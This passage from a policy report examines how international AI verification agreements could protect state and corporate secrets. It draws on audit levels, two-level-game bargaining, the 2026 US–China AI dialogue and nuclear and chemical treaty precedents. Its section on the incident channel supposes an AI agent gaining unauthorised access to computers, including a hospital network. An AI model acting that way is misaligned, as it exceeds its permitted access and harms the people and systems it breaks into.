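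*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted a year later, addresses part of this criticism. It lets the European Commission demand source code, model weights and the same access that a developer's employees have. In proceedings that could lead to a fine, it also gives different readers different levels of access. The accused developer receives the documents cited against it with other parties' business secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can read the full file, but they may not show the secret parts to their client. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them if disclosure would harm whoever supplied it more than it would help the defence.

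These rules are close to a system of compartments, and they show that regulators can run such a system for commercial secrets. They are a less useful guide to handling military secrets, because the AI Act excludes purely military systems and the Commission will seldom have to weigh a company's secrets against an army's. Whoever enforced an international agreement covering all large data centres would have to do so regularly.

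### Assurance levels are not secrecy levels

The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) rank how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company, not how risky a disclosure would be. At the lowest level, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system and largely trust what the company tells them. At the highest, called "treaty-grade", they assume the company may be trying to deceive them.

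| Level | Examples of what auditors gain access to | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Model outputs; a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Part of the training data; compute records; past incidents | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Internals of all models; the training data; internal messages about safety | Compromised chips or monitoring equipment |
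| 4. Very high | Buildings, at short notice; tamper-evident logs | Completely new ways to cheat |

The levels don't follow either party's ranking of sensitivity, even though auditors see more at each level. Auditors see some training data and past incidents at level 2, so a developer might object to moving up from level 1. Surprise visits to buildings begin only at level 4, so a state that worries most about its sites might not object until then.

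An assurance level also doesn't determine how sensitive the auditors' report is. Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusion for level 4 states only that hardware checks and logs confirm compliance with an agreed restriction. An inspectorate could probably send that to every member state. A level 1 report that explained how a model had written working attack code would need much stricter limits on who could read it.

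The two rankings can conflict even over the choice of auditors. Brundage and colleagues expect that level 4 audits may need people from several countries and people with security clearances, but a government may refuse to clear the foreigners. They also note that export controls can stop foreign nationals from seeing some information, and that auditors who work for several AI companies may carry secrets between them. Export controls reflect a government's fears, while shared auditors are more of a concern for companies.

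### When coarse tiers are enough

The conflict between the rankings matters much less if most checks reveal little. Suppose inspectors read a data centre's electricity meter once a month to estimate how much computing it could do. If both parties score that reading 3, it belongs in a low tier under any of the merging rules. Model weights belong in the top tier under all of them. An agreement that only capped the size of data centres might therefore need only two tiers, one for results that inspectors share with every member and one for secrets that never leave the site.

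Several checks of this kind are available now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates power monitoring as deployable for rough detection, but warns that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Adding data on network traffic and chip activity helps, and software using such signals has identified AI training with 95% accuracy. But that was only where the data centre cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work. Cloud companies' billing records are also usable now, but they reveal more, including which chips a customer used and for how long.

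A chip that counted its own calculations and reported only the total could give inspectors more precise evidence without revealing the workload. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread. Until then, the least revealing checks can support only fairly simple rules.

Whether coarse tiers work also depends on how often inspectors collect the data. A monthly meter reading reveals little, but readings every minute could show when an army's analysts are busiest or when a developer starts and stops a training run. Negotiators would have to limit the frequency of readings or put the accumulated record in a higher tier than any single reading.

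An agreement that restricted particular training methods would be much harder to fit into coarse tiers, because inspectors would need to see training code and workload records.

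## What changes when a state negotiates on behalf of its companies?

States would sign an international AI agreement, but private companies own most of the chips, models and records that inspectors would want to see. A company can't bargain directly with the foreign government, so it can only press its own government for better terms or resist the agreement later by suing, lobbying or refusing to cooperate. The government therefore needs terms that the other state will accept and that its own companies, ministries and legislators will not block.

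The political scientist Robert Putnam called this situation a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). Negotiators bargain with each other over a draft at one level, and at the other each seeks approval from the domestic groups that could block it. A negotiator's win-set is all the drafts those groups would approve. Two states can reach a deal only if their negotiators' win-sets overlap.

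On a hypothetical scale of inspection intrusiveness from 0 to 10, State B will accept nothing below 4, because weaker inspections would miss cheating. State A's government would accept anything up to 8, so the two could settle anywhere between 4 and 8. If A's AI companies can block anything above 6, the range shrinks to between 4 and 6. If they can block anything above 3, no deal is possible, even though both governments want one.

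American companies have several ways to block an agreement. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so opponents need to persuade only 34 of the 100. A president can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, but may still need Congress to pass a law that lets foreign inspectors into private buildings. Companies could lobby against the law or challenge it in court.

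Domestic opposition can also help a negotiator. If A's companies will block anything above 6, A's negotiator can truthfully tell B that demanding 7 would kill the agreement, and B may settle for less. A government therefore has a reason to let its companies complain loudly, so the other side has reason to doubt the complaints. The tactic can also backfire. If A claims it can't go above 5 and B claims it needs at least 6, the talks may collapse even though both would have accepted anything from 4 to 6.

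Putnam distinguishes deliberate cheating from involuntary defection, in which a government means to keep its word but can't get domestic groups to cooperate. If a data-centre operator turns inspectors away, the other state in the agreement may not be able to tell whether the operator or its government made the decision.

### Raising the bar for verification

Companies can obstruct an agreement without opposing it openly. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that politics as well as science determines how much verification is "adequate". In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. Opponents of a ban could point out that a country might muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. This was possible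 but difficult, and nobody knew for certain how well it would work.

An AI company could similarly ask whether inspectors would catch a training run split among 40 small sites. The question is reasonable, but stricter checks would reveal more secrets, which would give both the company and the army better grounds to object. Daley expects this cycle to be worse for AI than for nuclear tests, partly because AI tools can draw more conclusions from what inspectors collect. He suggests testing such objections against threats the parties agreed on in advance, with disclosed funding and independent replication. His prediction rests on nuclear history, since no government has yet proposed a draft AI treaty that a company could obstruct.

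Companies might also support an agreement. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that they have reason to fear that a disaster at a competitor could threaten the whole industry, and that verified rules would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by cheating. One set of checks could also save money by showing that a company complies with domestic law, corporate standards and an international agreement. But the savings depend partly on tools that need years of further work before they can protect state secrets. A leading company may also prefer no rules to rules that everyone follows. In the past, American chemical manufacturers supported the chemical weapons treaty, while drug companies resisted routine inspections for biological weapons.

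### How much do a company's losses count?

Even if no company can block the agreement, the choice of checks depends on how much the government cares about its companies' losses. In this example, which uses invented figures, either of two checks would satisfy the foreign government. Check X, a review of a developer's training records, causes a loss of 2 for the state and 8 for the firm. Check Y, an inspection of a data centre that also houses an army's computers, causes a loss of 6 for the state and 3 for the firm.

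Let $w$ be the weight that the state gives to each unit of the firm's losses. At a weight of 1 it treats them like its own, and at 0 it ignores them. The state prefers X whenever

$$2+8w<6+3w$$

which means whenever $w$ is below 0.8.

| Weight on the firm's losses | Cost of X to the state, as it counts it | Cost of Y to the state, as it counts it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | X |
| 0.5 | 6 | 7.5 | X |
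| 0.8 | 8.4 | 8.4 | Either |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | Y |

A state that discounts its firms' losses will therefore trade away their secrets to protect its own. If it gives those losses a weight of 0.5, it chooses X, although the state and the firm together lose 10 under X and only 9 under Y. Even a state that counts four-fifths of its firms' losses is indifferent between the two checks, so it doesn't have to be hostile to them to make this trade.

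The threshold of 0.8 is what the state saves by choosing X (4) divided by what the firm loses from that choice (5). The more the firm stands to lose, the lower the weight at which the state will protect it.

The firm can try to change the costs, for example by paying 1 to move the army's computers to a separate building, which lowers the state's cost of Y from 6 to 3. If the state gives the firm's costs a weight of 0.5, it now counts the cost of Y as 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5, which is less than the 6 it counts for X. The state therefore chooses Y, and the firm loses 4, including the 1 it paid, instead of 8.

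How much each option harms the state can also change. If officials come to see training records as a national asset, as they increasingly do in Washington and Beijing, the harm to the state from X might rise from 2 to 7. The state would then prefer Y at any weight. This would protect a company's training recipe, but not its incident records or the sources of its training data, which matter much less to the state.

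No government publishes such a weight, and it probably differs from company to company. One hint comes from an American rule of 16 November 2026, which requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts companies headquartered in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. American cloud companies can keep building in those countries, while the chip maker Nvidia may sell fewer chips to foreign cloud companies. Although the rule concerns sales rather than secrets, it shows that a government can protect one part of its AI industry at the expense of another.

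### What officials don't know

To apply even this simple rule, the government has to know how much each check would harm the firm, and officials often can't judge this themselves. They might protect a diagram of a model's architecture that competitors have already guessed, then hand over a log showing every time the developer restarted its training run and what it changed, even though a rival's engineer might learn more from the log.

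The state can ask the firm how much it would lose, but the firm gains by exaggerating. At a weight of 0.5, the state chooses X if the firm honestly reports a loss of 8. If the firm reports 12, the state counts the harm from X as 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 8, which is more than the 7.5 it counts for Y, so it switches to Y. Here the lie reduces the total harm, because the state was undercounting the firm's losses. But if the firm would lose only 5 under X, the same lie would raise the total harm from 7 to 9.

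Officials who expect exaggeration may discount every claim, which hurts honest companies. If they halve all reported losses, they treat the exaggerated 12 as 6 and an honest 8 as 4. Every company then has a reason to exaggerate. The details that would convince an official are often the secret itself, so honest companies also struggle to prove their claims, as xAI's lawsuit over California's training-data law showed.

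Officials could ask companies to rank their secrets instead of rating them, because a company can't put everything first. They could also limit how many items each company may protect. Both methods make exaggeration harder, but a company that fears lawsuits over its data sources can still rank them first and claim that its concern is competitors.

A company may also not trust its own government with an honest ranking of its disclosure risks. Regulators could use the ranking to decide where to look for trouble, and a government customer could use it to judge how much to demand in a contract. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating some of the same American developers whose secrets the government would have to protect in negotiations. Government departments also have different priorities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side in AI talks with China, but in November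 he complained about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting some chip exports, according to HeadTopics. A company that confided in the Treasury could not be sure which other departments would see the information.

A company would also struggle to find out how its government protects secrets in talks with other states. Bucknall and colleagues note that companies and academics who work with foreign partners have fairly detailed public rules to follow, while the process for managing risks between states is opaque.

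### When a state hides behind its companies

A state can also cite commercial secrecy to hide military activity. A government might tell inspectors that one hall in a data centre belongs to a private customer whose contract forbids visitors. This objection is legitimate if the customer and contract are real, but the government can make the same objection to hide a banned weapons project. The Soviet Union used this kind of cover to hide much of its biological weapons programme inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines and vaccines.

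Companies that overclaim commercial secrecy make it easier for a government to hide a banned project, even if they have nothing to do with the cheating. In a country with 20 data-centre halls, one of which runs a banned project, companies and the government might claim secrecy for 10 halls, including that one. If inspectors are allowed to examine two of the 10 closely and choose at random, they have a 20% chance of finding the project. With secrecy claims on only four halls, including the banned one, the chance would be 50%. A foreign government therefore has a reason to demand limits on secrecy claims, even if it cares little about the companies' profits.

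If a government claims that a military project belongs to a commercial customer, an independent company may refuse to go along. Its staff may know that no such customer exists, and the company would risk its reputation with other governments if the truth came out. But secrecy laws may stop its staff from speaking up. A company that takes orders from the state is an even weaker check, because it can confirm the false story.

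### Laboratories, state-directed firms and hosts

Private American laboratories can resist their government in public, which narrows the range of agreements that could win approval at home but makes the American negotiator more believable when citing domestic opposition. Putnam argues that a government under less domestic pressure can be in a weaker bargaining position because it can't as credibly claim that opponents at home would block a deal. A Chinese negotiator would have trouble convincing Washington that Alibaba might block an agreement that Xi Jinping wanted.

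Chinese negotiators can still point to divisions within the state. At the first official US-China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation included the ministries of science and industry, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and a Communist Party foreign-affairs office, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). The American delegation came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department. The Chinese foreign ministry's account named no companies on either side. An internet regulator and an industry ministry may disagree about which company records matter, but outsiders would rarely see their disagreement.

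Beijing may protect a national champion's training recipe more firmly than Washington would protect that of a company it was quarrelling with, so closer state direction doesn't necessarily mean that Beijing gives little weight to its companies' losses. But a Chinese developer has fewer ways to object than an American one if officials decide to give something up. It probably can't sue over a treaty or campaign against one.

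Countries that host foreign-owned data centres may care least about the owners' secrets. A host gets jobs, taxes and investment from the data centres, but most of the profits from a training recipe go abroad. If the host gives the foreign firm's losses a weight of 0.1, it counts the loss from X as 2.8 and the loss from Y as 6.3, so it lets the inspectors read the training records.

The foreign firm's main defence is the threat to invest elsewhere. If X would make the firm cancel an expansion worth 5 to the host, the host counts its loss from X as 7.8 and chooses Y. The threat works best before construction, because a company can send future chips to another country more easily than it can move a finished data centre. The firm's home government can also put pressure on the host. A country such as Malaysia may need more American chips, so American export licences give Washington influence over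 what that country could offer in a treaty.

### Who speaks for a multinational firm?

A single computing job can involve several governments. For example, an American cloud company might own a data centre in Malaysia and rent chips there to a Singaporean developer, which trains a model for a Japanese bank. Malaysia controls access to the building, the United States can regulate the cloud company and the export of its chips, Singapore regulates the developer, and Japan wants to protect the bank. An inspector's request for the workload log would concern all four governments.

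If an agreement assigns each data centre to the country where it stands, Malaysia would negotiate over the log even though it has the least interest in keeping the contents secret. If it assigns each data centre to the owner's country, the United States would negotiate for a building it can't enter without Malaysia's permission. Assigning the log to the developer's country would split responsibility for one building among dozens of governments, and inspectors could lose track of which chips they had counted.

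Research staff are also spread across borders. Bucknall and colleagues describe Microsoft Research Asia, a laboratory that the American company Microsoft set up in China in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, which greatly advanced the training of neural networks with many layers. If such a laboratory developed a secret training method today, the Chinese and American governments could both claim an interest in it. China might treat disclosing the method to foreign inspectors as an export, while the United States might object if Chinese authorities read the disclosure first.

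A company could exploit this confusion by asking whichever government offers the strongest protection to speak for it. One government could also order the company to open a log while another forbids it. An agreement between the United States and China alone would avoid few of these problems, because, as Daley points out, a working regime would also need other countries that host chips and cloud services to cooperate.

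Companies also have different interests. A chip maker might accept inspectors counting its chips if the agreement also let it sell more of them abroad. An American developer might oppose the same agreement because it would help Chinese competitors. A government that says it is protecting industry therefore has to decide which companies to protect.

### Who spoke for American AI companies in 2026?

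The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest that leading American companies have come to a joint position. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord with President Trump on 29 September. Amazon and Microsoft, which own many of the data centres that inspectors would want to visit, did not sign.

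The accord is voluntary and one page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main terms. Each company promises to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives their reports. The quoted terms don't mention trade secrets, but the companies have little reason to worry about exposing them, because the auditors report to each company's own board and not to the government.

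Business Standard's *US AI accord* also points out that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single testing method. A company can therefore hire an auditor it trusts and negotiate confidentiality in the contract. A foreign government would have little reason to accept the result as proof. But the companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards, and they could use these meetings to work out a shared list of secrets. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

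The companies may get another chance to influence the American position through the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. The group is due to consult AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. The group's published tasks don't include working out which company secrets an international agreement should protect.

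The promises to let outside evaluators work inside the laboratories came from the companies' chief executives. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment. These pledges let outsiders see more than the accord does, but they don't settle what the outsiders may tell anyone else. Embedded evaluators could help a government judge whether a company was exaggerating the value of its secrets, but companies that expected this would probably give them less access.

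The letter *Pacing the Frontier* came from employees, not from the companies. Engineers may know better than executives which details a competitor could use, but they have no authority to disclose them and have usually signed confidentiality agreements. Their letter therefore can't commit a laboratory to accept inspections, but it could still weaken an executive's claim that the whole company opposes inspections.

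### The US–China dialogue and the incident channel

The United States and China have started to talk about AI risks, but by late November 2026 neither government had publicly proposed terms for verifying limits on AI. Trump and Xi agreed in May to start an official dialogue. In September, the two governments announced they would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), which quotes the White House, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) give nearly the same account, except that Washington uses its preferred term for AI. Neither mentions inspections or company secrets.

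Economic officials run the US-China AI dialogue. China's commerce ministry places it under the two countries' trade talks, with Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng in charge, and says a first session has already taken place, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. This might help companies, since trade officials deal with commercial interests more often than defence officials do. But it also makes it easier for governments to trade a company's secrets for something unrelated, such as lower tariffs or more rare earth exports.

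No public account names anyone who represented AI developers in the dialogue. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was at the summits in Beijing in May and Washington in September, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had resigned by the next summit, in Shenzhen in November. His presence gave one chip maker access to the leaders, but there is no public sign that he spoke for the laboratories or discussed what inspectors might see.

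Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. Companies do much of this testing themselves, so a useful exchange could require the American government to describe methods that belong to those companies. General advice on organising a test would reveal little, but the actual questions and results could show what an unreleased model can do, which concerns both the developer and the state.

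The summit on 19 November produced less detail than this. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Governments can make a promise about military decisions without any company's consent, but it would be very hard to verify without access to the military systems they most want to hide.

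The incident channel is more likely to affect companies soon. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in either country, and expects that whether the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information.

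Such a report resembles check X in the invented example, because it may do little harm to the state but a lot to the company. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing would want to know how it got in, when the company noticed and whether other agents were still active. Washington might gladly answer to avoid a crisis. The company would worry that the answers would reach competitors or the hospital's lawyers. A company that expects its government to pass on everything may wait longer to report an incident, which would defeat the purpose of the channel.

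The threshold for an alert will therefore matter to companies. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects the governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. That would keep most near misses out of the channel. But a near miss can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt, so a high threshold protects companies partly by keeping the most useful warnings from being shared. As of 17 November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

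For now, company opposition may not be the main limit on what the United States will accept. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. The United States might therefore reject international inspections even if every laboratory supported them. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most that US-China relations can support. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

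## How did the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties handle state and business secrets?

Governments have negotiated inspections on behalf of private companies before. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons all depend on materials or equipment that civilian industries also use, so a serious search for weapons has to include private plants. Negotiators found terms that most nuclear and chemical firms could accept. But the talks on biological inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, citing risks to both national security and business information.

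### Nuclear inspections and commercial espionage

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognised five countries as nuclear-weapon states and barred its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Those members also had to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian uranium and plutonium don't end up in bombs. West Germany and Japan were building large nuclear industries, and they feared that inspectors would take their technology to competitors in countries that faced no inspections. West Germans worried particularly about inspectors from the Soviet bloc.

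West Germany also had objections unrelated to secrecy. Some conservatives opposed the treaty because it would make the country's lower status permanent, and the finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, compared it to the Treaty of Versailles. For an ally, industrial espionage was a more respectable complaint than losing the chance to build a bomb, so the official complaints may overstate how much German firms feared inspectors.

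President Lyndon Johnson responded on 2 December 1967 by offering to let the IAEA inspect all nuclear activities in the United States, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". Britain soon made a similar offer. Johnson's offer did not stop inspectors from stealing German secrets, but it exposed American firms to the same risk, so inspections would give those firms less of an advantage. It also separated state secrets from business secrets by facility, since weapons plants stayed closed and commercial reactors became eligible for inspection. The formal agreement took effect only in 1980. The IAEA has inspected few of the eligible American plants since then, because it learns little from checking civilian reactors in a country that openly has nuclear weapons.

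*The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) describes a similar complaint about unequal exposure in the talks on conventional forces in Europe. The United States wanted inspectors to monitor weapons factories. France and Britain refused because the treaty area would have included their factories but not those in North America or in Soviet territory east of the Urals.

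After the NPT took effect in 1970, governments agreed on what inspections would involve in INFCIRC/153, the model for the agreements that non-nuclear members sign with the IAEA. Under these agreements, the IAEA must protect commercial and industrial secrets, and it may not pass on what it learns, apart from limited reporting to its board and to staff who need the information. It may ask only for the minimum information it needs to do its job. A state can insist that inspectors read an especially sensitive design on the state's premises, so that no copy goes to IAEA headquarters in Vienna. It can also ask for a boundary around a production step that involves a commercial secret. Inspectors then measure the nuclear material going in and coming out without watching the step itself. States also approve inspectors in advance and can send escorts with them, as Greco notes.

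Governments and state-funded laboratories often spoke for the nuclear industry. West Germany, which had complained loudly about espionage, helped design a check that it could accept. Researchers at its Karlsruhe nuclear centre developed the idea of tracking material with instruments at a few "strategic points", and the NPT's preamble endorses this approach.

Limiting inspectors to declared material and agreed points helped Iraq hide a secret weapons programme, which they discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Part of the programme was at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had been visiting for years. Later in 1991, Greco wrote that there had been few cases of alleged misconduct by IAEA staff, none very significant. He thought the IAEA's experience showed the danger of exaggerating the need for confidentiality. In 1997 the IAEA adopted an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in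 the states that accept it. The protocol still lets a state restrict that access to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons.

Centrifuge plants posed a different problem, because governments and firms wanted to protect the same secret. Centrifuges spin uranium gas to increase the share of the isotope that reactors and bombs need. A good design is commercially valuable and can also help another country build a bomb. In the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan obtained centrifuge designs while working for a Dutch contractor and used them in Pakistan's weapons programme. Operators and their governments therefore had reason to keep inspectors out of the halls where the machines ran. But from outside, inspectors could not rule out that an operator had rearranged the pipes to make bomb-grade uranium.

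Between 1980 and 1983, six governments with centrifuge technology worked out a compromise with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Inspectors may enter the centrifuge halls a limited number of times a year, at about two hours' notice. They follow an agreed route from which they can see the pipework but not the inside of a machine. This protects the valuable part of the secret, which is inside the machines, because evidence of cheating would be in the pipework. Secrets can also get out through people who work in the industry, as Khan's theft showed.

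### How industry helped write the chemical treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. States signed it in 1993, and it took effect in 1997 with its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). According to the Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, the treaty monitors private plants to an unprecedented extent. During the negotiations, Greco thought it could put confidential information at greater risk than any earlier arms control agreement.

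Greco treats business and state secrets as separate problems that became prominent at different times. The chemical industry raised concerns early on about losing business information. National security had stayed in the background but was becoming more important by 1991. Some developing countries cited it as a reason to resist intrusive inspections, and US administration officials increasingly wanted a limited right to refuse inspections requested by other countries.

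Trade associations represented the chemical industry. They met regularly with negotiators in Geneva, attended a conference of governments and firms in Canberra, and in June 1991 submitted a joint paper on how to check that plants were not making weapons. Frederick Webber, president of the main American group, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), later said protecting business information had been the industry's top priority. His association helped draft the rules on reports and inspections, then tested them in practice.

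The negotiators also had evidence from trial inspections. Britain carried out four at military sites and concluded that inspectors could check even a place that stored nuclear weapons without learning its secrets. Reports on several trials found that confidentiality problems were much easier to solve when the inspectors and the site's staff cooperated. But cooperative trials provide little evidence of how a government with something to hide would behave.

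In the 1960s, the chemical industry lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, an earlier ban on using chemical weapons, and promoted more spending on chemical warfare. Winzoski (2011), in *Opting Out of the Iron Triangle*, attributes the industry's later support for a treaty largely to its damaged reputation. Its products included Agent Orange, the toxic herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, and the seven firms that veterans sued over it settled for $180 million in 1984. Supporting a treaty could help repair the industry's image, and Winzoski argues that firms will accept costly rules if they expect the rules to protect their long-run profits.

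Chemical firms also had a more immediate reason to support ratification, because the treaty restricts members' trade in certain chemicals with countries that don't join. A White House fact sheet, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, cites the CMA's estimate that the United States could put $600 million of annual sales at risk by not joining. The CMA was an interested party, but its estimate shows that the treaty offered firms a commercial benefit in return for their secrets.

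### What the chemical treaty protects

The negotiators relied mainly on managed access to protect both state and business secrets. The inspected state negotiates with the inspectors over where they may go and what they may see. It may put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and restrict sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present. It may also let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of opening all of them. A state that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' questions in some other way.

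The treaty's Confidentiality Annex governs what happens to information after the OPCW receives it. Information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the head of the OPCW's staff judges that a leak could damage that state or the treaty. Companies cannot make this designation themselves. Greco noticed this in the draft and suggested that states should at least consider the views of inspected companies. A firm therefore depends on its government to recognise its secrets and label them correctly.

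The OPCW's grading system changed between the 1991 draft and the final version.

| 1991 draft | Final system |
|---|---|
| Open to the public | No classification |
| Member states only | Restricted |
| OPCW staff only | Protected |
| Must not leave the inspected site | Highly protected |

The rows don't match exactly because the draft sorted information by who could receive it and where it could go, while the final levels sort it by sensitivity. The draft would have made it clearer who could not receive the information, but the final system is more flexible. Using a single scale has probably caused less trouble here than it would in AI, because most routine industrial inspections take place at civilian plants and raise few military questions.

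According to the Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*, the US government marks all facility information in its declarations as "protected". It marks business information that inspectors receive on site as "protected" or "highly protected". OPCW inspectors may not reveal confidential information for five years after they leave their jobs.

American law also defines confidential business information very broadly, to include research data, prices, plant designs, operating methods and the quantities of chemicals a plant uses. A company doesn't have to prove that its process is unusual, whereas a judge expected xAI to prove this about its training data. The government's forms already identify most of the confidential entries. If a firm wants to protect anything else in a declaration, it must explain how disclosure would hurt it competitively.

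These rules protect firms' information from the public and competitors much better than from their own government. The public generally can't get the information through a freedom-of-information request, although officials can release it if they decide this is in the national interest. But the Department of Commerce must share it with other federal agencies that need it to enforce the treaty law "or any other law", and with a congressional committee with jurisdiction if the chairman or senior minority member asks in writing. If a chemical firm told an inspector about a leaking pipe, an environmental regulator could therefore find out too.

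*The chemical weapons conventional legal issues*, an Argonne National Laboratory paper written before the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, warned that a firm could lose business information to a national government as well as to the treaty's governing body. It concluded that neither this risk nor the constitutional questions about searches justified opposing the treaty, but that Congress needed to address both in law.

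Congress passed a law in 1998 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the treaty, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) is not liable when one of its staff leaks a secret, so Congress let companies sue the US government for certain kinds of harm that inspectors cause. If a firm won't let inspectors in voluntarily, officials must get a warrant. The law also lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, but a company cannot permanently refuse one just because it might reveal a valuable process.

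The treaty itself contains no such right of refusal. According to a report by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1996), an inspected state may protect information unrelated to the treaty, but must make every reasonable effort to let inspectors do their job. The American exception therefore goes beyond what the negotiators agreed, and other countries could copy it. The exception matters most for challenge inspections, in which one member asks the OPCW to inspect any site in another. No member requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, so the exception has not really been tested.

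### Chemical firms that disagreed

Not all chemical companies shared the CMA's view of the treaty's inspections, as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) shows. It is the record of a hearing that Senator Jesse Helms held on 15 April 1997 about the treaty's effects on American business, nine days before the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26.

Helms complained that the CMA represented only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000. The publisher Steve Forbes put the number at up to 8,000 and said the United States would hand its secrets to foreign competitors "on a silver platter". The White House estimated that the treaty would affect about 2,000 companies, and that about 1,800 of them would only have to report the range of their output. It also pointed out that the CMA's members had more than 90% of the country's capacity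 for making basic chemicals. A separate association of mostly small manufacturers supported the treaty too, so the dispute was not simply between large firms and small ones.

Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas firm with about 200 employees, explained why small speciality manufacturers had more to lose from inspections than large companies. Large companies make commodity chemicals such as ethylene by methods that anyone can license or read about. They compete on the size and location of their plants and the price of their raw materials, so an inspector would learn little about their methods that competitors didn't already know. Dixie made small batches of speciality chemicals by methods it had developed itself, and someone who watched one of its reactors could learn the ingredients, temperature, pressure, catalyst and reaction time. Johnson supported the aim of the chemical weapons treaty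 and said the paperwork was manageable, but he thought that if a product's manufacture was inspected, Dixie would probably lose its technology for that product.

William Reinsch, the Commerce Department official who would oversee the inspections, replied that plants like Dixie's would face no routine inspections for at least three years. After that, his staff would ask the company what it wanted to hide and write an agreement that kept inspectors away from it. This would help a firm that trusted the department to understand its business, but it offered less reassurance to one that considered its whole production line secret.

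A senior figure at Sterling Chemicals signed the CMA board's letter supporting ratification. At almost the same time, the company's president wrote to Helms that letting foreign inspectors see its process data was "not acceptable". He also worried that American environmental and workplace-safety officials who accompanied the inspectors would cite the company for violations. A trade association can therefore sincerely endorse an agreement while its members object to important parts of it.

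Other opponents misunderstood what the treaty would require. Wayne Spears, whose company made plastic pipe fittings, said he would not risk letting anyone study his factory. Senator Joe Biden replied that Spears's company was not subject to inspection at all. Biden was right about routine inspections, but a challenge inspection can in principle take place anywhere.

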